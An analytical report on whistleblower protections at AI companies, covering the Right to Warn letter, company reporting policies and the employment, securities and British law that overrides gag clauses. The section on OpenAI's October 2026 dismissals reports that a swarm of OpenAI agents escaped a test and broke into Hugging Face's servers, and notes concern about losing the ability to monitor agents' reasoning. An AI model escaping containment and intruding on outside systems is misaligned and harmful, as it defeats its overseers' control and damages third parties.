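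Seeing a colleague lose her job is the clearest deterrent. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow adult content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI maintains it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), she lost her job within weeks of objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety, and the company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

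The timing of the firing proves little, because a safety executive's job includes objecting to launches, and almost any dismissal of one will follow soon after an objection. But a company that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for an unrelated reason, and outsiders cannot see the personnel file that might show the real one. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for a stronger federal law, write that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation, and that this sends a message to remaining employees. How much an employee has to prove depends on the statute she relies on.

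Her colleagues have to act without knowing which account is right. A colleague with $1.5 million in unvested equity might have put her risk of dismissal for objecting to a launch at 2%. If the news raises her estimate to 5%, the expected cost of objecting rises from $30,000 to $75,000, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

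## The Right to Warn letter and the reporting channels inside companies

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had already told most former staff that it would not enforce its non-disparagement clauses. The signatories asked all the leading AI companies for a broader promise not to punish staff who warned about risks, including, in some cases, staff who disclosed confidential information to the public.

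Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not expect "bespoke structures of corporate governance" to change this, by which they probably meant arrangements like OpenAI's non-profit board. That left employees to hold the companies accountable, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act. The signatories considered whistleblower law insufficient because many of the risks came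 from lawful activity.

### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering covers more than cancelling, so a company that let a critic keep her units but excluded her from every tender offer would break the promise. The promise covers only criticism about risk, and a company could keep it while still forbidding former staff to criticise how it pays people.

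The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff can reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" implies that staff should not have to take the company's word that it cannot identify them. But even good software cannot protect someone's anonymity if the contents of the report identify her. If six people were in the room when managers at Larkfield, the invented developer, refused two more weeks of testing, a complaint about the refusal probably came from one of the six.

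The third principle is a culture of open criticism, in which staff may take their concerns to the public as well as to the board, regulators or an independent organisation, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected". On its face, this would let staff disclose evidence that is confidential but not a trade secret, such as the managers' refusal.

Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against staff who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, staff would remain free to go public.

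### When staff could disclose confidential information

The signatories defined an adequate process as one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. A hotline to the company's own compliance team does not qualify. Few companies would have met this standard in 2024, so the fourth principle would have let most staff go public at once.

The letter's wording leaves unclear whether staff may share confidential information when their company has no adequate reporting process. Staff in that position may report their "concerns" to the public, but the letter mentions sharing confidential information only where a process has failed. A company could argue that staff without a process may voice only opinions. That reading makes little sense, because it would give people more freedom to disclose at a company whose reporting channel had failed than at one that had never built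 a channel.

The fourth principle also lacks the third's exception for trade secrets. Staff need only avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", which suggests that they could publish a trade secret if they could not give the warning without it. Federal trade-secret immunity is much narrower and protects only confidential reports of suspected violations of law. A company could promise not to bring its own legal claims against the employee, but it could not waive the claims of others, such as a business partner whose secrets appeared in a published test report.

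### Objections to the proposal

The hardest question is who decides that a process has failed. Suppose a Larkfield researcher takes the test report to the board, which reads it, hears from the managers and approves the launch. She thinks the process failed, while the board thinks it worked and she lost the argument. The principle protects anyone who disagrees with a launch if employees decide for themselves, but almost nobody if the company decides.

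A reasonableness test would help. OpenAI already uses one for internal reports, which count as good faith if the employee reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". A deadline like the one in European rules on public disclosure would also help. Neither would settle a case in which the board has answered promptly but a reasonable expert could disagree with its answer. The independent organisation would be the best judge of such a case because it could read the whole report, but somebody would have to appoint and fund it.

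The term "risk-related" has a similar problem. The signatories' examples of risk range from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so nearly any complaint about an AI product could qualify. That breadth does little harm when someone is only giving an opinion, but it is harder to defend when she is publishing internal documents, and a company could reasonably ask for a narrower definition in that case.

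Companies also worry that staff could use the principle to excuse leaks of know-how. The principle covers only information shared publicly about a risk, so it would not protect the conduct that xAI alleges against Xuechen Li, who is accused of copying files for himself. But rivals can read public documents too. Larkfield's warning about its new mix of training data is hard to understand without the mix, so publishing the mix might count as necessary. The principle would then protect someone who had published instructions for making models more dangerous. In such a case, the signatories' own concern for safety is a reason to take the warning to a regulator or an expert body instead.

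A company that could not punish leaks might share less information with its staff. Suppose 200 employees can read a report of a serious danger, and each has a 1% chance of warning someone outside. The chance that at least one does so is about 87%. If protection from punishment raised each person's chance to 5%, but the company cut the number of readers to 20, the overall chance would fall to 64%. Protection would still raise the overall chance unless the company cut the number of readers below about 40. These figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, and nobody knows how much companies would restrict access. Restricting it would also hurt the companies, because people who cannot see a test result cannot help fix the problem.

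### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI responded in general terms. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society, according to Platformer. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it says it introduced in April 2024. A week before the letter, it also announced a Safety and Security Committee made up largely of board members, VentureBeat reported. Neither the statement nor these earlier measures addressed the letter's four principles.

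Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests, doubted that big technology companies would accept such terms. She told TechRepublic that they were about as likely to agree to the terms and enforce them as software engineers were to be held accountable the way structural engineers are. She thought op-eds, pressure on boards and withheld investment might achieve more than an open letter. Her doubts were justified about confidential information, since OpenAI's 2026 policy still treats media leaks as misconduct, with limited exceptions in its European appendix. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

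### Who can receive a warning

Employees can take serious concerns to several places, but the ones that best protect the company's know-how tend to be the least independent of it.

| Recipient | What it can do | How well it keeps know-how secret | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or compliance team | Fix the problem or delay a launch | Very well, since nothing leaves the company | It may want the launch, and it may work out who complained |
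| Board | Overrule or replace managers | Very well | It relies on managers for information and may side with them |
| Regulator | Demand documents and seek penalties, if a law gives it the power | Well, if officials have a duty of secrecy | It may lack expertise, or power over lawful conduct |
| Independent expert body | Assess the technical evidence | Fairly well, under a confidentiality agreement | It cannot compel a company to act or to share documents |
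| Press | Create public pressure quickly | Poorly | It may miss a dangerous detail or be unable to check the claim |

Raising a concern with a manager is a sensible first step. OpenAI explains in its policy that safety concerns are often best discussed in ordinary research and launch meetings because judging them takes a lot of context. A colleague who knows the system can also dismiss a mistaken worry in minutes, before anyone has disclosed confidential information.

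But internal reporting carries risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, first reported inside their company, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same 1,000 people, and 100 of them suffered retaliation, about 13% of those who reported internally first would have suffered it, compared with 2% of the rest.

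The two figures describe different groups, though, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The gap is still a good reason for an employee to see a lawyer before sending a serious complaint to her own compliance team.

A board has more power than any manager but may know less. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the board was not told in advance that the company would release ChatGPT in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Staff who report directly to the board could give it such information. A board can also fail to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days and most of them left.

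Regulators can keep a trade secret confidential while they investigate, so they are the best recipients for something like Larkfield's training mix. But they may have no rule to enforce. Elected officials can ask questions without such a rule, though companies may refuse to answer. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) cites a member of Congress who said that OpenAI had refused to tell legislators about other incidents involving its AI agents. An employee's report could at least help legislators know what to ask about.

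An independent body is most useful for checking whether a worry is sound. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. This protects the company's secrets, but experts who cannot see internal documents such as test reports can say only whether the worry is plausible. Outsiders normally need the company's cooperation to see more.

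Journalists need no permission, and their reports can bring quick results. OpenAI began to retreat from its exit terms the day after Vox published its first article. Some warnings in the press reveal no secrets, and readers can assess them without seeing internal documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error.

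Claims about unreleased systems are much harder to assess. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that more than two dozen sources believed the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. With that many sources, the fear is unlikely to be limited to a few disgruntled people. But readers cannot test the models, and a source who gave enough detail to prove the claim would probably breach her confidentiality agreement.

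### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute involving contact with outside safety organisations. The background was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to investigate.

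Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

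Balesni had worked with other companies on a commitment to preserve that ability. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Koch and his co-authors report that Wang, by her own account, accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

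OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not describe the breach. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

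The critics have their own interests. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, and the researchers are in dispute with a former employer. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the reasons OpenAI gave the three looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed for each person, although the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. He also notes that later Wall Street Journal reporting suggests the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. That would explain the timing but would not show that any of the three leaked anything, and outsiders still cannot tell which account is right.

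The fourth principle would not clearly have helped the researchers, because it protects people who share confidential information publicly, and they say they dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs. The third principle fits better because it would let staff take concerns to an independent organisation as long as they protected trade secrets, though OpenAI could still have argued that the researchers had failed to do so. OpenAI promises in its published policy that staff may go to government bodies without asking first, but it makes no such promise about groups like METR. Staff who talk to METR therefore depend on the company's view of what they may say, and they may not find out that they have said too much until they lose their jobs.

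### What the published policies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the three-page document for lacking detail on specific protections and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January 2026 version is thirteen pages long and gives the compliance team the central role.

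The new policy partly addresses the signatories' complaint about lawful risks. Staff can report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if it involves nothing illegal. OpenAI's examples include gaps in testing and failures to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, and says it cannot identify people who use the Integrity Line anonymously.

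OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and decides whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people are already deciding. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. Larkfield's researcher could use such a channel to make sure the board knew about the failed test, but she could not insist that anyone investigate it.

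AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leaders beforehand, though the company said it was already revising the policy. Serious gaps remain. Staff have no way to appeal, and it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives, or whether staff could enforce the promise against retaliation in court beyond what the law already requires. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason.

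Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. Separate policies, unpublished at that point, cover other misconduct. By July 2026, Anthropic listed two further routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

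Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of the company's own policy, so staff have fewer breaches to report when the company loosens that policy. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, and reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. An employee who thought Anthropic should have kept its old commitment could argue for it in the general forum, but she would not be reporting a breach.

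Anthropic promised to monitor its reporting system and have it reviewed internally and externally. AIWI hopes this will lead the company to publish how many reports it receives and what happens to them, which would give outsiders more information than a policy can. AIWI reported that, as of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. The Information reports that an unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's campaign to get policies published.

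### How outside bodies rate them

The most detailed scores come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) compared the companies with ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, which scored 8.35. Individual items could score up to 10. The institute published new scores that November.

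| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Google in November) | 1.54 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |

The three highest scores rose sharply in four months but remained well below the July benchmark. Part of the rise may reflect better information about the policies rather than better protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic, for example, had not published its policy in November and scored 0 for policy accessibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the company had described its policy in a survey. Outsiders could not check such answers against the policy itself.

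Google had the highest overall score in November 2025, and full marks for telling staff about outside reporting and their right to use it. Some of its British staff were then under the lifetime non-disparagement clause that Andreas Kirsch later made public. High scores can therefore be misleading, because a good policy is of limited use to an employee whose contract appears to forbid what the policy allows.

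The Future of Life Institute's newest ratings, in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) published in July, cover the companies more broadly. The best of nine companies received a B for governance and accountability, and four received an F. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 points (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and Kirsch published Google's clause.

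## What general employment, securities and whistleblower law already overrides

Before any legislature passed a statute on AI, several general rules already made parts of these agreements void, or risky for a company to use, and a company cannot escape those rules by rewriting its whistleblowing policy. Most of them protect only reports of unlawful conduct, so they do much less for an employee who is worried about something dangerous but legal.

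| Rule | Who can rely on it | What it covers | Does it reach conduct that is lawful but dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Anyone who contacts the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | No, unless the company misled investors about the danger |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected breaches of any law, reported to the authorities or inside the company | No |
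| California Government Code, section 12964.5 | Current and departing employees in California | Unlawful acts in the workplace | No |
| US labour board's *McLaren Macomb* decision | Most private-sector employees who are not supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Only where the danger bears on working conditions |
| Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Current and former workers in Britain | Protected disclosures | Yes, if someone's health or safety is at risk |
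| The contract-law requirement of consideration | Anyone whose employer gave nothing in return for a promise | Whatever the promise covers | Yes |

### Reports to the securities regulator

In 2010 Congress set up a programme that rewards people who give the SEC useful information about breaches of securities law. When a case brings penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. To stop companies from undermining the programme by contract, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which since August 2011 has forbidden anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement over such a communication counts as impeding it. The rule protects contractors, investors and former staff as well as current employees.

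A company can break the SEC's whistleblower rule even if nobody is known to have been harmed. From 2020 to 2024, about 148 people who left the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed severance agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC acknowledged that it knew of nobody against whom the company had enforced the waiver, and nobody who had stayed silent because of it. Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some templates. It still paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per signer. The SEC now pays fewer awards and chooses its cases more narrowly, but it continues to enforce this rule strictly, according to *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

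The rule also binds private companies such as OpenAI. Troutman Pepper (2023) reports that Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that impeded hundreds of its clients from reporting, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

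The rule does not protect an employee whose concern has nothing to do with securities. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, releases the model that exceeded its safety limit. If Larkfield had assured investors that it would never release such a model, an employee could report a possible fraud to the SEC, and no contract could lawfully stop her. If it had told investors nothing about the limit, she might have no securities violation to report.

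Listed companies tell investors much more than private ones, so Anthropic's staff have had more company statements to check since it listed in November 2026. The listing also brought them under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids listed companies to punish staff for reporting suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Employees cannot waive this protection in an agreement.

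### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In June 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's contracts. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on 1 July with a letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and reported it on 13 July. The complaint is confidential, so the public knows the allegations only from the letter and what the lawyers have said.

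KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, sets out four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
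- Staff had to waive the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Kohn also told The Post that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law and did not recognise their right to report violations to the government.

The allegation about consent is probably the most serious, because an employee who needs her employer's permission to report cannot do so anonymously. It resembles the SEC's first case under the rule, in which the contractor KBR paid $130,000 in 2015 for warning witnesses not to discuss its internal investigations with outsiders without its lawyers' approval.

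The general release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others. It made signers give up money from agency proceedings. OpenAI could answer that they gave up only money from the company, while the SEC pays awards from a separate fund, but a departing employee with a week to sign might not have noticed the difference. The release weakens the allegation about consent, because it let signers give information to any state or federal agency. The release's exceptions did not extend to the joining agreement, however, and the whistleblowers complained about employment agreements as well as exit papers, so their case may depend on documents that nobody has published.

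The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, says the complaint also sought an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements might have scared employees out of disclosing.

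In OpenAI's first reply, spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not address the allegations about consent and awards.

On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for the revised agreements, a list of any SEC investigations since 2023, and records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. Those records would have been direct evidence on the allegation about consent. OpenAI had not yet handed over documents his staff had requested in July, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint from The Post.

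OpenAI responded that staff were free to raise issues with any government agency, and that in May it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees". Altman wrote much the same on X, and said that the company had also voided its right to cancel vested equity. But OpenAI's May memo had kept mutual clauses in force, so "all" was an overstatement unless OpenAI had since released the people who had signed them. Former staff could still cite the word "voided" in court as evidence that OpenAI had ended their obligation and not merely decided against enforcing it.

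Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. No penalty, settlement or other outcome appears to have become public by November 2026. This is only weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC usually keeps investigations confidential until it brings a case. It normally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could act until 2029 over agreements signed in early 2024.

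OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would not be a complete defence, as Foot Locker's case shows. At the rate Foot Locker paid, though, 500 improper agreements would cost OpenAI only about $500,000. Former staff might gain more from an official notice that they are free to report, like the one KBR agreed to send its employees.

### California's whistleblower law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects many of their staff. Employers may not adopt or enforce rules that prevent employees from reporting a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law, or punish employees who report one. Employees can report to a government agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to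 believe that someone has broken the law.

California law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Under section 1102.6, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had objected to adult content in ChatGPT, in January 2026. If her objections included a report of suspected lawbreaking, and a court found that the report contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her over the discrimination allegation regardless. Section 1102.5 would not apply if she had warned only that the launch was unwise.

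The section also does not protect people who go to the press or to private organisations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) applies this limit to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. It quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who says he knows of no law protecting disclosures to external safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers because he did not know what they had shared, but Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned its infrastructure architecture, which sounds more like know-how than evidence of danger.

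Section 1102.5 leaves another gap because it exempts employers' rules that protect trade secrets, and action against employees who break those rules. Suppose a Larkfield researcher suspects a violation and gives an official a test report that includes the company's new mix of training data. The federal immunity protects her from liability under trade-secret law, but Larkfield could argue that section 1102.5 does not stop it from dismissing her. She would be safer leaving the mix out of her first report and letting the official ask for it.

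### California's limits on non-disparagement terms

Since 2019, section 12964.5 of California's Government Code has forbidden employers to require, as a condition of employment, a non-disparagement clause that stops staff from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Since 2022 the ban has also covered separation agreements. A clause that restricts what staff may disclose about workplace conditions must state that they remain free to discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. They can discuss it with anyone, including a journalist.

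The section belongs to California's law against discrimination and harassment, so an AI company would argue that an "unlawful act in the workplace" means something done to staff. An employee could reply that the definition includes any conduct she reasonably believes to be unlawful, such as hiding an incident that the company had to report. Under either reading, she must be describing an unlawful act, and the employer may still protect confidential information that doesn't involve one.

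The same section gives a departing employee a reasonable time, of at least five business days, to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI gave its staff seven days. That usually includes five business days, so the deadline may have just met the minimum, but it would have fallen short in a week with a public holiday. A former employee could also argue that five business days was not a reasonable time to consider a document that put most of her wealth at risk.

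Section 232.5 of the Labor Code is the only one of these California provisions that does not require a legal violation. It forbids employers from making staff promise not to disclose information about working conditions. A safety tester could probably rely on it to tell people that her team worked 80-hour weeks before a launch. It does not let her disclose proprietary information, so she could not also reveal the test results.

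### The labour board's 2023 decision

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the US the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied it to standard severance terms. McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had permanently laid off eleven front-desk staff in 2020 and offered them severance agreements (National Law Review, 2023). The agreements forbade statements to other employees or the public that could "disparage or harm the image of" the hospital, according to Sidley's *U.S. Employers Need to Reconsider Use of Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions* (2023). They had no end date. The Board held in 372 NLRB No. 58 that an employer can break the law by offering an agreement like this, even if nobody signs it.

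That clause is very similar to OpenAI's. Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Board's general counsel, advised afterwards that a clause might be lawful if it forbade only statements that an employee knows to be false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. OpenAI's clause also applied to true statements.

The decision does not cover many of the people who know most about AI risks. The Act does not protect managers who make company policy or supervisors, including anyone who uses their own judgment to direct other employees' work and is responsible for it. The head of a safety team therefore probably could not rely on the decision, though a research engineer could.

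The protected subject matter is narrow too. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that a television station could dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a dispute over renewing their union contract, but the leaflets did not mention it. An AI researcher who publishes an article about her employer's weak safety tests would be in a similar position. She would have a better case if she and her colleagues complained that managers gave them too little time to test models properly, because that concerns their own working conditions.

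A federal appeals court upheld the result in McLaren Macomb in September 2024, but only on the facts of the case, without deciding whether such clauses are unlawful in themselves, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB* (2024). In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew Abruzzo's guidance. Only the Board or a court can overturn the decision, but the general counsel chooses which cases to bring. In March 2026 the Board found similar terms unlawful in a doctor's severance agreement, according to Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?* (2026). The Board now has a Republican majority, and Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), published that June, suggested that it might reconsider the decision.

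Even if the decision survives, it offers little to most people who signed OpenAI's release. An employee normally has to bring a charge within six months, and OpenAI stopped using the clause in its standard exit papers in 2024.

### Section 43J and the lifetime ban on criticism

British law protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament added in 1998, a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer has no legal force to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. According to *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), this applies to any agreement between them, not only the employment contract. It therefore covers exit agreements and separate confidentiality agreements.

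Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its subject and its recipient. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers disclosures about crimes and breaches of legal duties, but also about dangers to "the health or safety of any individual". The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A London researcher at Larkfield could therefore report the model's score on the virus test even if releasing the model was legal. Under section 1102.5, her colleague in California would first have to point to a law that Larkfield might be breaking.

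The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* is stricter about whom a worker tells. It protects her fairly readily if she tells her employer or her lawyer. She can go to a regulator that the government has named for the subject if she also reasonably believes that the information is substantially true. If she goes to the press, she must not be acting for personal gain and the disclosure must be reasonable. Normally she must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up if she did. That last condition doesn't apply if the failure is exceptionally serious, but a tribunal still considers whom she told when it decides whether she acted reasonably. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, warns in its guide *43J* that the section is "not a magic bullet" and that workers find it much harder to win protection when they go to the media.

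The words "in so far as" decide what happens to Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. Section 43J does not void the whole clause, but makes it unenforceable wherever it would block a protected disclosure and leaves the rest in force. Its effect on a former DeepMind researcher would depend on what she wanted to say:

| What she does | Does section 43J protect her from the ban? |
|---|---|
| Tells a named regulator that a safeguard failed and people are in danger | Yes, if the matter falls within that regulator's remit |
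| Gives a newspaper the same evidence after managers ignored her report | Possibly, if a tribunal finds that going to the press was reasonable |
| Says that Google should not sell AI to the military | Probably not, since this is an opinion and discloses no information |
| Complains that Google wastes money | No |

Section 43J applied to the clause whether or not it mentioned protected disclosures. Andreas Kirsch's complaint that the clause had no exemption for them is still valid, because a worker who reads her contract without a lawyer would think it forbids every disclosure. Economists have found that employees often obey clauses that courts would not enforce.

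Parliament has since restricted these agreements further, but the new limits do not cover safety concerns. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will void terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. Crossland Solicitors expects this to take effect in 2027 and notes that it will not apply to existing agreements (*Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026).

### Vested equity as payment for silence

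None of these statutes voids a promise not to criticise a company on the basis of public facts about lawful conduct. Contract law might void such a promise if the company gave no consideration for it. Under section 1605 of California's Civil Code, a benefit counts as consideration only if the recipient was not already entitled to it.

The Aestas agreement, which set the rules for OpenAI's equity, let a departing employee keep her vested units if she signed only a release of claims. OpenAI offered her nothing beyond those units for promising not to criticise it, so on this argument the promise never bound her.

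OpenAI would have two main replies. First, the Aestas agreement required a release in a form acceptable to the company, so OpenAI could argue that the employee was not entitled to her units until she signed whatever form it chose. Second, courts require only that each side gave something, not that the exchange was fair. The employee could answer that a company must use such discretion in good faith, and that the right to choose a release's wording does not allow it to add unrelated promises. Her answer seems stronger, because neither the section on releases nor the exit letter mentioned criticism.

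Section 206.5 of the California Labor Code voids a release that an employer demands before paying wages it owes. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court treated restricted shares as wages, but held that an employee who resigned before his shares vested had not earned them. An OpenAI employee whose units had vested could argue that she had earned hers. OpenAI could reply that its units, which were shares of possible future profits, were not wages, or that she had not fully earned them until she signed the release.

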